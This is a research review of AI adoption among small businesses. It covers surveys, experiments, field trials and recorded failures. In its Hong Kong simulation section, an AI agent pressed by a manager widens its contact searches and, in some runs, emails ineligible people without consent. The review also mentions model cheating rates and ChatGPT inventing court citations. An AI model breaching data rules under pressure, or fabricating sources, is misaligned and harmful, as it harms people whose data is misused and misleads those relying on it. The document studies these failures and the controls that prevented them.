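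Upwork, a marketplace for freelance work, asked directly about agents in a survey of 750 American business leaders, TechInformed reports. Its research institute separately analyzed the 195 who led companies with 10 to 99 employees. Of those 195, 41% were piloting agents to support decisions, 36% to retrieve information, 34% to automate workflows, and 34% to plan multistep work across systems. Smaller shares had moved on to wider use, most commonly for data analysis (27%).

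The Census figures make those shares hard to believe for small firms in general. No more than 28% of firms in that size range used AI of any kind by October 2026, whereas 41% of the leaders Upwork surveyed were piloting agents for one purpose alone. Upwork's sample also came from professional services, health care, manufacturing, retail and technology, so it left out building contractors, trucking firms and restaurants. Only 69% of these leaders were very or extremely confident that their leadership team agreed on what an AI agent is, so some of the pilots may involve ordinary chatbots.

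### Why the estimates run from 16% to nearly 90%

Other surveys give much higher figures. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Empowering Small Business* (2026) reports that 66% of small businesses use AI, up from 58% a year earlier. Goldman Sachs' *AI Presents a Major Opportunity for Small Businesses* (2026) reports 76% among 1,256 owners who had taken part in the bank's small-business program. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, UK, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of their firms actively use AI. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares several more sources, including Ramp's payment index and a McKinsey survey.

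| Who was counted | What counted as use | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 3,500 UK businesses, early 2025 | Currently uses at least one AI technology | 16% |
| 4.6 million small US firms banking with Chase, to December 2025 | Has ever paid for an AI service | 17.7% |
| US employers, two weeks to November 1, 2026 | Used AI in any function in those two weeks | 25.0% |
| US customers of Ramp, September 2026 | Paid for AI that month | 55.9% |
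| US small businesses, Chamber of Commerce, 2026 | Uses AI | 66% |
| Executives in four countries, published 2026 | Firm actively uses AI | 69% |
| Participants in Goldman Sachs' program, early 2026 | Currently uses AI | 76% |
| US executives, Atlanta Fed survey, November 2025 | Share of workers whose firm has adopted AI | 78% |
| 1,719 respondents in 97 countries, McKinsey, mid-2026 | Regular use in at least one function | Nearly 90% |

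Some of these surveys count firms and others count workers. Suppose nine firms with ten employees each do not use AI, and a tenth firm with 300 employees does. Then 10% of firms use AI, but 77% of workers are at a firm that does. American employment is also concentrated in large firms. According to the figures in Allen's note, firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95% of all firms and employ under 27% of workers, while the 0.9% of firms with 250 or more employ 56%.

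Allen thinks this difference, together with the kinds of firms each survey samples, explains most of the gap between the Census Bureau's 18% at the end of 2025 and the Atlanta Fed's 78%. Weighting the Bureau's responses by employment closes only part of that gap. It raises the rate from 18% to 32%, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which leaves 46 points to other causes.

One of them is the wording of the question. Until November 2025 the Bureau asked about AI used "in producing goods or services", so a manufacturer whose office staff used it for email could truthfully answer no. Once the question covered any business function, the rate in manufacturing rose by 7.5 points, from under 5% to about 12%. A later change in wording seems to have had less effect. Willison discovered that, after an executive order in September 2026, the Bureau replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with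 "Super Intelligence" and explained in the question that this was the new name for AI. The share of firms answering yes was 24.6% in the last survey with the old wording and 24.2% and 25.0% in the next two.

The surveys also sample different groups. Owners who sign up for a business training program are probably quicker than most to try new tools, and so are companies that manage their spending through Ramp. More than a third of McKinsey's respondents worked for organizations with over $1 billion in revenue. One weakness of the Census survey is its low response rate, though it is unclear whether AI users are more or less likely than others to respond.

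Survey results also depend on who answers. In late 2025, about one Census respondent in ten didn't know whether the business used AI. Senior executives should be better informed, but they may also feel pressure to report some use. Whoever answers, "use" can mean very little. The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten saw no effect on employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years.

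The Census figure is the best one available for small firms. Allen recommends it for estimating the share of businesses that have adopted AI, because its respondents represent the mix of firms in the country. The owner surveys are more useful for comparing answers within one group than for estimating how common anything is.

### Whether owners fear falling behind

If the treadmill argument holds, many owners should report adopting AI because they expect to lose business to rivals who have it. The official American data cannot confirm this, because the AI supplement has no question about why a firm started using AI and doesn't mention competitors. Firms with no plans to use AI, however, can choose from ten specific reasons for not using it.

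Nationally, 56% of firms had no plans to use AI in the next six months. In North Carolina, where the NC Department of Commerce found results close to the national ones throughout, the reason such firms chose most often was that AI was "not applicable to this business". The second most common was a lack of knowledge about what AI can do. An owner losing customers to a rival's AI receptionist would hardly call the technology inapplicable. Some of these owners may not know what their rivals have bought, but most of them did not feel whatever competitive pressure exists.

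The same list of reasons also included the answers that AI is not yet mature enough and that it had failed to meet the firm's expectations when tried. Both ranked below "not applicable" and lack of knowledge, so most firms that don't use AI do not seem to be deliberately waiting for a more reliable product.

Polls of owners provide only indirect evidence of competitive pressure. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's survey, 78% of AI users thought that limiting their access would slow their growth, and 75% thought it would hurt their bottom line. These owners value the AI they have, but that doesn't show they bought it out of fear. The Chamber also lobbies on AI regulation, and questions about "limiting access" suit that purpose. TechInformed reports that 32% of small-firm leaders in the Upwork survey described agents as critical to their company's strategy. Upwork says these leaders are "operating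 on conviction while they wait for major productivity gains". Of the 74% who had seen gains, most put them at 25% or less.

If owners are more confident in agents than their results warrant, the cause could be fear of rivals, but it could equally be an informational cascade or a good experience with a cheap tool. A survey could distinguish these by asking owners what they expected to happen if they did not adopt agents.

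The British government has come closer to asking businesses about competitive pressure. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026) is based on 3,503 telephone interviews with businesses between January and April 2026. It covers the main reasons for adopting AI and the idea that adoption is inevitable. But an owner may see AI as inevitable without fearing any particular competitor, for instance because the accounting software now comes with it.

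Indirect evidence mostly counts against the idea that thin margins push firms into AI. If financial distress were the main motive, struggling firms should be over-represented among AI users. But firms that use AI in more functions perform better commercially, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*. Yotzov and colleagues found higher use at more productive firms, and AI users in the Chamber's survey were at least seven percentage points more likely than other small businesses to report growth in sales, profit and staff.

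AI may have caused some of these firms' better performance, so they were not necessarily stronger when they adopted it. An average across all users is also weak evidence about the few that are in trouble. Carriers that lose $10 on every load could still be the most tempted to let an agent run unsupervised, even if most of them buy no agent.

### What firms check before they rely on it

The Census Bureau doesn't ask about testing either. In its AI supplement, it asks what changes a business made in order to use AI, and the choices include training staff, hiring people who know AI, buying equipment and developing new workflows. A firm that spent a month comparing an agent's bookings with its calendar could have recorded that only under "other". Most AI-using firms reported no changes. This is equally consistent with small firms skipping validation and with firms using chatbots to write emails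 and having nothing to validate.

Among the AI users in the Goldman Sachs survey, 49% said they lacked technical expertise, 48% had difficulty choosing the right tools and 50% worried about privacy and security. Of all the owners surveyed, 73% wanted more training and resources to implement and evaluate AI. An owner who struggles to choose between products is unlikely to have estimated how often each one fails. These owners had also been through a business program, so owners in general may well know less. But only 14% had fully integrated AI into their core operations, which limits the damage a bad choice could do.

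A survey of larger firms suggests that many of them also use AI with little oversight or measurement. For *AI for SMBs*, Jimenez and Bindels (2026) surveyed 1,600 leaders of small and midsize businesses in 28 countries on behalf of SAS, which sells analytics and AI software. Every business had at least 100 employees, more than about 97% of American firms have. Jimenez and Bindels placed 37% of the businesses in the earliest of four stages, "experimental", where AI use is informal, nobody oversees it and firms rarely measure what their pilots achieve. Another 33% were running pilots with no settled way of expanding the ones that worked, and only 9% had reached the final stage, where firms track the effects systematically.

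The effects in question are business results such as time saved, which a firm can track closely without counting an agent's errors. SAS also has a commercial reason to describe its potential customers as unprepared. Still, if companies with hundreds of employees and an IT department rarely measure what a pilot achieves, a six-person firm probably measures less. The fixed cost of testing is another reason to expect this.

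Many small-firm leaders seem to have become confident in AI agents before measuring how well they work. In the Upwork survey, 62% of leaders at firms with 10 to 99 employees were very or extremely confident about handing high-stakes tasks to AI agents. The 195 respondents were not a random sample, and even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about seven points. The figure also doesn't show that anyone had handed over such a task. It matters because leaders who are already confident have less reason to pay for a test.

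Upwork's respondents were running pilots, which are a kind of test. How good a test a pilot is depends on whether somebody counts the errors, and over how many tries. Wheat and colleagues cite a 2025 survey by Thryv, a software company for small businesses. It found that more than half of the small businesses using AI were "still testing and exploring the tech", where "testing" seems to mean trying it out.

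The British survey has sections on usage policies and on human input or oversight, so it covers human review during use, which is a different safeguard from testing beforehand. For a thin-margin firm, review may be more realistic than testing because it costs a little on each job instead of a large sum up front, but it is also easier to skip on a busy day. Neither the Census Bureau's data nor any of the American owner polls gives the share of small firms that measured an agent's error rate before relying on it.

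### Who advises the owner

An owner who can't evaluate a product might still get good advice. Wheat and colleagues cite a 2025 technology survey by the National Federation of Independent Business, an American association of small firms, in which 28% of small businesses had learned about new technologies from vendors and 13% from other owners.

Sellers were more than twice as common a source as fellow owners. In Akerlof's market for lemons, the seller knows more about the product's quality than the buyer does, and here the seller is often also the one who introduces the product. This can mislead an owner even when the vendor is honest, because the demonstration uses the vendor's price list instead of the contractor's.

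The 13 percent figure for other owners looks low for the cascade argument, which assumes that firms watch each other. However, a firm can copy its neighbors without talking to them. An owner can see from a vendor's list of local customers who else has signed up, but not how it went for them. The survey also covered technology in general, so owners may have different habits with AI.

In OECD research cited by Wheat and colleagues, 31% of self-employed people met their need for technology skills through family and friends, while small and medium-sized firms more often reassigned existing staff (46% and 44%, respectively). This may help explain why, in the Chase records, firms with employees but less than $250,000 in annual revenue had an adoption rate of 27.6%, compared with 19% for businesses with more revenue but no employees. Wheat and colleagues suggest that having somebody available to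 set up the software matters more than having money, though that person may not be able to judge the software.

Some advisers are independent of AI vendors. In the Goldman Sachs survey, 85% of owners supported the AI for Main Street Act, a proposal to have the Small Business Administration and its local development centers offer training and outreach on AI. In Europe, chambers of commerce help firms find uses for AI and build skills, according to the foreword to Colajanni's paper. These bodies are better placed than vendors to advise owners because they have no product to sell. But their stated aim is to spread AI, so they may spend more time helping owners get started than explaining when not to use it. The Census Bureau's only question about advice is whether a firm used vendors or consultants to install or integrate AI, without distinguishing between the two.

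### If most small firms have stayed out

One objection is that the rush to deploy immature agents may involve only a small and unusual minority of firms. Three-quarters of American employers did not report using AI in the latest Census survey, and the share is even higher in trucking, construction and restaurants. Most firms that pay for AI spend less on it than the price of a tank of diesel, and at most a few percent of firms used agents that take over real work. Small firms seem to be starting with writing and research, which are easy to check and undo, as we would expect if the argument for waiting is right.

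This is mostly right as a description of 2026, and it rules out the broad claim that competition is already forcing small firms in general to deploy agents. It doesn't rule out the narrower concern, partly because 1.8% of the more than six million American employers with fewer than 500 staff is still over 100,000 firms. Many of the people an agent's mistakes would harm are customers of the firm using it, and low adoption elsewhere doesn't protect them.

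With the question worded identically, the share rose by 7.3 points between mid-November 2025 and early October 2026, an increase of about two-fifths. New firms are adopting AI fastest. In the Chase data, it took 77 months for 10% of the small businesses that started in 2019 to have paid for AI, but only about six months for those that started in 2025. In trades where firms open and close often, new entrants could raise adoption even if no established owner changes their mind.

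Broad averages can also hide adoption rates in a particular trade. The 5.4% figure for transportation and warehousing combines storage companies, trucking firms and freight brokers, so even rapid adoption among brokers would barely change it. The Chase sample also includes businesses without employees, such as a driver with one truck, who has little office work to delegate.

Some firms start using AI without deciding to. Payment records miss AI that vendors add to software a firm already rents, and Wheat and colleagues cite OECD research showing that small firms acquire AI this way. If the vendor of a contractor's scheduling system adds an agent that answers customers' messages, and switches it on by default, the contractor has deployed it without buying it. The competitive pressure in that case falls on the vendor, which has its own rivals and may have thousands of contractors as customers.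 The Census Bureau's form has no question that would distinguish that contractor from one who had tested the agent for a month.

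## Experiments on pressure, instructions and unsafe choices

Unlike surveys, experiments can show what the same firm would have done under different conditions. Since 2023, researchers have run them on simulated firms, paid volunteers and real small businesses. None of these experiments changed how much competition a firm faces, so each tests only part of the argument about competitive pressure.

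### An agent whose manager wants more recipients

*Intent Drift at SME Scale* (Voroshilov, 2026) simulated a Hong Kong asset manager, a small or medium-sized enterprise (SME) with 38 staff, a compliance consultant who comes in two days a month and nobody in charge of security. The firm's AI agent could search 415 invented contact records, look up portfolios, read shared documents and send emails, which the simulation logged but did not deliver.

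The agent's job was to send quarterly performance updates only to existing clients whom the firm had classified as professional investors and who had consented to direct marketing. In Hong Kong, using someone's personal data for marketing without consent is a crime that carries up to three years in prison. In the main version of the data, only 14 of the 415 contacts qualified.

Voroshilov wrote two sets of instructions. One stated the three conditions in a single sentence, and the other told the agent only that it "helps the team with client communications and quarterly reporting". Voroshilov argues that small firms deploy agents with instructions like the second set because their rules exist mainly in a compliance officer's head. The paper offers no data on how common this is, but it is plausible. A heating contractor, for example, may know which customers have asked not to be called and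 never think to tell the agent.

Each time the agent reported that it had finished, a manager complained that it had reached too few people. The manager's messages became more urgent ("I need a serious number by end of day"), but the manager never named an ineligible group or gave permission to break a rule. If the agent asked whom to include, it got a stock reply telling it to use its judgment.

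| Conditions in the instructions | Messages from the manager | Runs that searched beyond the eligible group | Runs that emailed ineligible people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated | None | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Stated | One, asking for wider outreach | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Stated | Three | 15 of 15 | 2 of 15 |
| Stated | Six | 15 of 15 | 4 of 15 |
| Left out | Six | 15 of 15 | 13 of 15 |

The runs with six messages differed only in the instructions. The agent emailed ineligible people in 4 of 15 runs when the conditions were stated and in 13 of 15 when they were left out. The paper's abstract exaggerates this contrast by giving "two of fifteen" for the stated conditions, a figure from the milder runs with three messages. The corrected gap is still large, and one at least this big would appear by chance in about 1 in 400 experiments if the instructions made no difference.

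The breaches also differed in size. When the conditions were stated, the runs that went wrong emailed 31 people instead of the 14 who were eligible, and the extra 17 appear to be contacts whose professional status was recorded only in free-text notes. When the conditions were left out, the worst run emailed 220 people, 206 of whom (94%) were ineligible. The abstract gives 94% as the share without demonstrable consent, but the detailed results show that 131 of the 220 (60%) lacked consent and another 75 were ineligible for other reasons.

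The evidence that pressure caused the emails is weaker. When the instructions stated the conditions, the agent emailed ineligible people in none of the ten runs without pressure and in four of the 15 with six messages. If pressure had no effect, all four would still fall in the pressured group about 11% of the time. Voroshilov also did not test vague instructions without pressure. An agent that has not been told about consent might email the wrong people even then. If so, the main danger for a small firm is leaving the consent requirement out of the instructions, and competitive pressure matters mainly because it leaves the owner too busy to include it.

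The table leaves out breaches that came from bad records. In every run, even without pressure, the agent emailed one to five people whose eligibility the firm could not prove, because duplicate records contradicted each other. In some runs it also put up to 50 addresses in one visible field, which showed each client who the others were. A firm could find both of these ordinary errors by testing the agent on its own data.

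### Searching widely and sending narrowly

When the agent received three or more messages, it widened its search in every run, but it usually emailed nobody new if the conditions were stated. After a complaint, it repeated the search without one of the conditions, which brought in up to 213 ineligible contacts. In most runs it then told the manager that these people did not qualify. Voroshilov recorded 108 such refusals across 30 runs. In one refusal, the agent replied that it could not "manufacture a number that isn't there". In another, it cited the privacy law by name, although its instructions mentioned no law.

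Voroshilov treats the wide search as a failure in itself because it left the agent one decision away from a crime. More charitably, a careful clerk might pull the same list to explain to the boss why nobody on it can be used. The paper leaves open whether building such a list already counts as unlawful use of personal data.

On either reading, the searches contain information that the sent emails do not. At the three-message rate of 2 breaches in 15 runs, a firm that tried the agent five times and checked only who got an email would see nothing wrong about half the time, whereas it would see the widening every time if it checked the search log.

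Reading the emails would not help much either, because the fault was in who received them. Each one had the right return, a correct comparison with the benchmark and a polite closing. In high-risk cases, Hong Kong's financial regulator asks firms to have a person review what an AI model writes before it reaches the user. Voroshilov points out that this reviewer could approve every email and miss the breach. Reading an agent's messages is also the cheapest check available to a small firm, so the owner would need to check the recipients as well.

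### Which condition the agent gave up

The manager asked for a bigger pool. In the main data, dropping the professional-investor condition would have raised it from 14 people to 94, and dropping the consent condition would have raised it to 140. The agent dropped the investor condition and kept consent. Voroshilov then changed the consent records so that only eight people qualified. Dropping the investor condition would now have raised the pool to just 19, while dropping consent would still have raised it to 140. The agent dropped consent in all 15 runs.

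Voroshilov concludes that the agent gives up whichever condition yields extra recipients most easily, regardless of legal seriousness. The second set of records fits that explanation well. The first fits it less well, because the agent kept the consent condition even though dropping it would have added 46 more people than dropping the investor condition. The agent may instead have given up the less serious condition while that produced a usable number, and broken the criminal law only when nothing else would. Two sets of records are too few to decide between these explanations.

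The same agent with the same instructions broke different rules because the records differed. A vendor that has seen its product respect consent at one customer therefore can't promise it will do so at the next.

Voroshilov also tested four controls together: repeating the purpose at every turn, restricting what the search tool can return, logging each step, and checking each recipient before an email goes out. With these in place, none of 25 pressured runs emailed an ineligible person, and 23 reached all 14 people who qualified.

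### How much weight the simulation can bear

Voroshilov, who sells advice on AI governance in Hong Kong, alone designed the study, wrote the manager's messages, scored the breaches and invented the controls. The firm in the study and its records are fictional. Voroshilov presents the work as proof that the failure can happen, and does not claim that 13 in 15 is the rate at real firms.

Almost all the runs used DeepSeek's deepseek-chat. Two used OpenAI's GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and both hit a step limit before finishing, though one had already emailed 28 ineligible people. Much stronger models are now available. The paper's subtitle attributes compliance to deployment practice, "not model capability", but a study that relies almost entirely on one model can't compare the two. Gray Swan's tests, in which cheating rates ranged from under 1% to over 60%, suggest that the choice of model matters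 a good deal.

Voroshilov is unusually open about mistakes in the simulation. In early trials, the search tool ignored misspelled field names, so a search meant to be narrow returned everyone. Another fault put the most eligible contacts at the top of every list and hid the rest, which made the agent look safer than it was. Voroshilov discarded 51 runs because of such faults. A contractor testing an agent on a vendor's demonstration calendar could be misled in the same way and would be less likely to find out.

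Asset management is also not a low-margin industry, and the manager's pressure came from partners who wanted better engagement, not from a rival. The experiment shows what can happen once pressure reaches an agent, but not whether competition produces that pressure.

### Two players in a race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired human volunteers online and told each one to act for a company in a technology race. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them forward one and a half.

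Unsafe also paid more in each round. Two players who both chose Safe earned 1 unit each, and two who both chose Unsafe earned 2 each. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one, so the average was nine. The player who was further ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and a tie split the prize. Nine rounds in which both players chose Unsafe earned each of them only 18 units, so the prize made up most of a winner's earnings.

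At the end of the race, a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in it. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A winner who chose Unsafe in six rounds out of nine, with a maximum risk of 60%, had a 40% chance of losing everything.

Of the 471 people recruited, 340 finished, and the main analysis covers 338, who chose Unsafe about 58% of the time. Before collecting data, the researchers registered two predictions. They expected people to choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and they expected a person's general taste for risk, measured with a choice of gambles, to predict their choices. Neither prediction held. Players chose Unsafe 56% of the time whether the maximum risk was 60% or 90%. A group with a maximum of 10%,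 which the researchers added after seeing early results, chose Unsafe 64% of the time.

The more interesting findings come from unplanned analyses. The best predictor of a player's choice was the rival's previous move. In the main analysis, the odds that a player would choose Unsafe roughly doubled after the rival had done so. In a different statistical model, which the researchers had planned, the odds rose by about a third, an increase just short of the usual threshold for significance.

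The evidence is weaker for the title's claim that falling behind drives unsafe choices. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step behind was associated with about one-third higher odds of choosing Unsafe. That estimate is barely significant at the 5% level in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). The estimates reverse for players who had just chosen Unsafe, with those ahead somewhat more likely to choose it again. Fernández Domingos and Han caution that these patterns don't prove cause and effect, because every choice depends on the whole history of the race.

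It is doubtful how far these results apply to firms that buy AI. The players were developers competing for a single prize, whereas a plumber gets no such prize for being the first in town to use an agent. The players also knew which option was unsafe and saw what their rival had chosen. A plumber can see that a competitor's phone is answered at midnight, but not whether the competitor tested its agent, and doesn't know how often the competitor's agent or their own fails.

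Real firms should be less careful than the players, because an agent's mistakes also harm the firm's customers, whereas a setback in the experiment hurt only the player who took the risk. But an owner risks a business rather than a few pounds, which should encourage more care. Every player had a rival, so the experiment cannot show how the same people would have chosen without one.

### Insurance in a simulated market

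Insurance could affect both how many firms adopt AI and how many survive its failures. In *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure*, Yuan, Wei and colleagues (2026) simulated 300 firms, 197 of them small, that decided over 300 days whether to rent AI and whether to insure it. A copy of the language model Qwen3-8B made each firm's decisions based on a description of the firm's finances, recent losses and neighbors.

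The losses were based on the failures of an actual AI agent that did office tasks in a test environment, such as cleaning up files, updating records and drafting emails. A program scored the results, and formulas turned the failures into losses for each firm, depending on how much it relied on AI and which vendor it had picked. The researchers ran the market three times with insurance available and three times without, keeping everything else the same.

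With insurance, 84.4% of firms were using AI at the end, compared with 75.0% without it, and an average of 1.3 firms went bankrupt instead of 4.3. Adoption was 26 to 30 percentage points higher over the whole period but only about 9 points higher at the end, so insurance mainly made firms adopt sooner. The firms paid $7.8 million in premiums and received $4.7 million in claims, but their combined capital still ended about 2% higher than without insurance, because fewer firms failed and more of them got the productivity gains assumed to come from AI.

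The researchers chose the productivity gains, the size of the losses and the price of insurance. They also built in much of the copying, because the design drew on the theory of informational cascades and the model was given the number of its neighbors that used AI. The finding that simulated firms follow their neighbors therefore adds little to that theory. The simulated levels are also far from reality. Three-quarters of the simulated firms used AI without insurance, about three times the share of American employers in late 2026.

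The simulation's largest gap for safety is that it holds moral hazard constant. Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care when someone else pays for the damage, as in Shavell's model. The simulated firms could adopt, insure, renew or cancel, but they could not test an agent first, so insurance could not make them test less. Yuan and colleagues also track the firms' financial losses but not harm to their customers. If insurance leads more firms to use agents that fail just as often, total failures will rise, even if fewer firms go out of business.

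### Trials with real small businesses

Field trials study real firms instead of invented ones, though most have tested advice or training rather than agents that act. The best known is reported in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024). The trial gave half of 640 business owners in Kenya an AI adviser on WhatsApp, built on OpenAI's GPT-4, and the other half a standard business guide. It ran from May to November 2023, and the owners worked in trades such as food and drink, farming and car washing, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*.

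The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports no detectable effect on average revenue or profit. But owners whose businesses had been doing badly did nearly 10% worse with the AI adviser, while those who had been doing well may have gained more than 15%. Both groups asked similar questions and got similar answers, so the difference seems to have come from which advice they acted on.

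This matters for thin-margin trades because the owners who lost were the ones with the least to spare, and an owner in trouble may be the keenest to try something new. The trial does not show that they were keener, since it assigned the adviser at random. The adviser also wasn't an agent, because owners still had to carry out each suggestion themselves. With an agent, owners use more of their judgment at the start, when they set its instructions and permissions, which is where the Hong Kong simulation went wrong. No trial has yet measured whether struggling owners write worse instructions.

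Newer models presumably give better advice than GPT-4 did in 2023. That would help owners who follow bad suggestions more than it would help owners who pick the wrong suggestion from a good list.

A later trial with 515 high-growth startups, a very different kind of firm, found large gains (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026, *Mapping AI into Production*). According to *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?* from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, every startup got access to leading AI models and technical training. A randomly chosen group also saw case studies of companies that had reorganized their work around AI, while the rest attended workshops on general business practice.

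The startups that saw the case studies found 44% more uses for AI, were 18% more likely to gain paying customers and earned 1.9 times as much revenue. The revenue gains were largest among the top tenth of firms, so the typical startup gained much less than the average. Stronger businesses also did better in Kenya, although the startup trial did not find that weaker firms lost money.

The treatment in this trial was, in effect, news about what other firms had done, so it is the closest any field trial has come to testing how firms respond to one another. The response was strong. With equal access and training, firms that saw others' examples used AI in more places. But the case studies described successes, and the trial did not test how firms would respond to reading about failures as well. An owner who hears mostly from vendors gets a similar selection.

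One startup in the trial sold field services, the category that includes heating and plumbing repair. It replaced its dispatcher, bookkeeper, scheduler and collections staff with a chain of AI modules. A small contractor could copy this arrangement, but it removes the people who might notice a wrong booking. The reported results cover revenue, customers and tasks completed, but not errors. The program lasted ten weeks, which may be too short for a disputed invoice or a missed repair to lead to a claim. The gain over a comparison group also doesn't show how much would survive competition from rivals using the same tool.

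More ordinary firms may benefit too. J-PAL, a research center that runs trials of anti-poverty programs, describes ongoing work in the Czech Republic in *AI for social good*. Small and mid-sized businesses there increased their profits relative to similar firms after their workers were trained to use AI for operations, marketing and finance. Training staff, rather than buying an agent, leaves someone in the firm who can spot a bad answer.

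Small online retailers can get AI without choosing or testing it. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and Zhang, 2025) reports randomized experiments that measured the short-term effect of AI on sales, with millions of users and products on a large cross-border shopping platform that ran the AI itself. A platform can spread the cost of such tests over all its sellers, and a vendor of scheduling software could do the same for plumbers, though a test that measures sales would not count wrong bookings.

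*AI Adoption* (Aristidou, 2025), one of several trials still under way, is registered with 300 to 400 small and medium-sized firms in the UK. All of them attended a half-day workshop in December 2025. Some then got a year of free AI tools, and others got the tools plus nine months of free consulting. Comparing these two groups should show whether expert help matters more than access, as Koch and Wellbrock's argument about scarce integrators implies. Only about 50 firms are planned for each group, so the trial will detect only fairly large differences.

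*The impact of an AI platform advisor on informal firms in Indonesia* will measure sales, profits, employment and management quality among unregistered businesses, with a final survey due in 2027. *Testing an LLM-Based Intervention Tool in Uganda*, registered in June 2026, will test a customized language model with entrepreneurs in Kampala.

The UK trial will measure how many AI tools each firm uses, the share of staff who use them, revenue and new products. It will also record whether firms finish their AI action plans and train their staff. The registered outcomes do not include errors, customer complaints or whether anyone tested a tool before relying on it, so a firm that installed several untested agents would score well on adoption.

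## Recorded failures and who paid for them

Incident records cover mistakes that field trials leave out, because a judge, a regulator or an angry customer wrote about them. The best records involving small firms concern lawyers who filed invented citations, Air AI, which sold phone agents to small businesses, and a coding agent that deleted a database that several car rental firms relied on.

### Invented citations in court

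An AI model that drafts a legal brief may cite court decisions that don't exist, with plausible names and correct formatting. The best-known American example is *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a personal injury claim against an airline. According to Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, the claimant's lawyers used ChatGPT because their research subscription gave them limited access to federal decisions, and their brief cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the other side and the judge questioned these, the lawyers filed copies, which ChatGPT had also made up. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

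Most of the tools in these cases are chatbots rather than agents, since a lawyer files the draft. But the cases show how well human approval works, and that is the safeguard a small firm is most likely to rely on when it uses agents. Conditions for human approval are unusually good in court because the lawyer has a professional duty to check, looking up a citation usually takes minutes, and an opponent has every reason to catch a mistake.

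Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and researcher, started the database in April 2025. It lists court decisions that found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, plus a few in which AI use was only alleged. In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn (2025) analyzed 114 American cases from the database, decided between June 2023 and early October 2025, in which a lawyer or paralegal had filed such material. Some cases involved more than one firm, so there were 129 firms in total, counting two government offices. Of these, 65 were solo practices and 51 had two to 25 lawyers, so 90% had 25 lawyers or fewer.

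### How many litigators work in small firms

The 90% figure means little unless we know what share of lawyers who go to court work in small firms. If that share were also 90%, we would expect small firms to account for 90% of bad filings even if they were no more careless than other firms.

The most useful base rate comes from the *FJC Civil Rules Survey* by the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the US federal courts. The survey was answered by 2,690 lawyers in civil cases that closed in late 2008, and where they worked depended heavily on whom they represented. Pfefferkorn attributed 64 of the 114 cases to the plaintiff's side, 35 to the defendant's and 15, such as bankruptcy and family matters, to neither. The "expected" column below combines the survey's percentages in those proportions. For the 15 cases on neither side, it uses the figures for lawyers who represent both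 plaintiffs and defendants.

| Where the lawyer works | Mainly plaintiffs | Both sides | Mainly defendants | Expected | Found by Pfefferkorn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solo practice | 32.8% | 14.0% | 1.9% | 21% | 50% |
| Firm of 2–25 lawyers | 59.4% | 48.4% | 33.6% | 50% | 40% |
| Larger firm, government or other | 7.8% | 37.6% | 64.5% | 29% | 10% |

Solo practices and small firms together should account for about 71% of the cases, so most of the 90% reflects who goes to court. Solo lawyers account for all of the excess, appearing more than twice as often as expected. Firms of 2 to 25 lawyers appear somewhat less often than expected.

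The survey is an imperfect match for Pfefferkorn's cases because it is old, covers only federal civil cases, and leaves out categories such as Social Security appeals. Pfefferkorn's cases also include state courts and family law, where solo lawyers are probably more common, so the expected share of solo lawyers is probably above 21%.

Other base rates also suggest that solo lawyers are overrepresented in Pfefferkorn's sample. In the Duke Bolch Judicial Institute's *Survey of Members of Seven National Bar Organizations* (2019), 12% of 503 respondents practiced alone and 43% worked in firms of 2 to 25, but a quarter of respondents belonged to the American College of Trial Lawyers, whose members are hardly typical litigators. In the State Bar of California's *Bar Brief 3* (2019), which covers 93,200 lawyers, 21% practiced alone and 37% worked in law firms, so about 36% of those two groups combined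 were solo. Many of them never go to court. Even if every lawyer in Pfefferkorn's sample had represented plaintiffs, about 33% should have been solo. Instead, 50% were, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance in a sample of 129.

A few repeat offenders don't explain the high share of small practices either. Five lawyers, all solo or in small firms, account for 12 of the 114 cases, but counting each of them once leaves the share at 89%.

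### Why solo lawyers stand out

A solo lawyer has nobody else to read the draft. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) note in *Who Checks the Citations?* that lawyers have told courts they lacked the time to check what AI wrote. Pfefferkorn also points to heavy caseloads, illness and caring for relatives, which are hardest on lawyers who work alone.

How lawyers are paid may matter too. In the Federal Judicial Center's survey, 71% of plaintiffs' lawyers worked mainly for a contingent fee, a share of whatever the client wins, while 75% of defendants' lawyers billed by the hour. Lawyers who bill by the hour can charge for time spent checking citations, but lawyers on a contingent fee earn nothing extra for it, so they have a stronger reason to save time. These lawyers also usually worked in small practices, so the data can't separate the effect of fees from the effect of practice size.

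Some of the gap may come from differences in who gets caught. A solo plaintiff's lawyer often faces a larger defense firm that has good research subscriptions and a client who pays for checking. Large firms that discover an error may also correct it by letter before a judge writes a decision, and errors without a decision usually don't enter the database.

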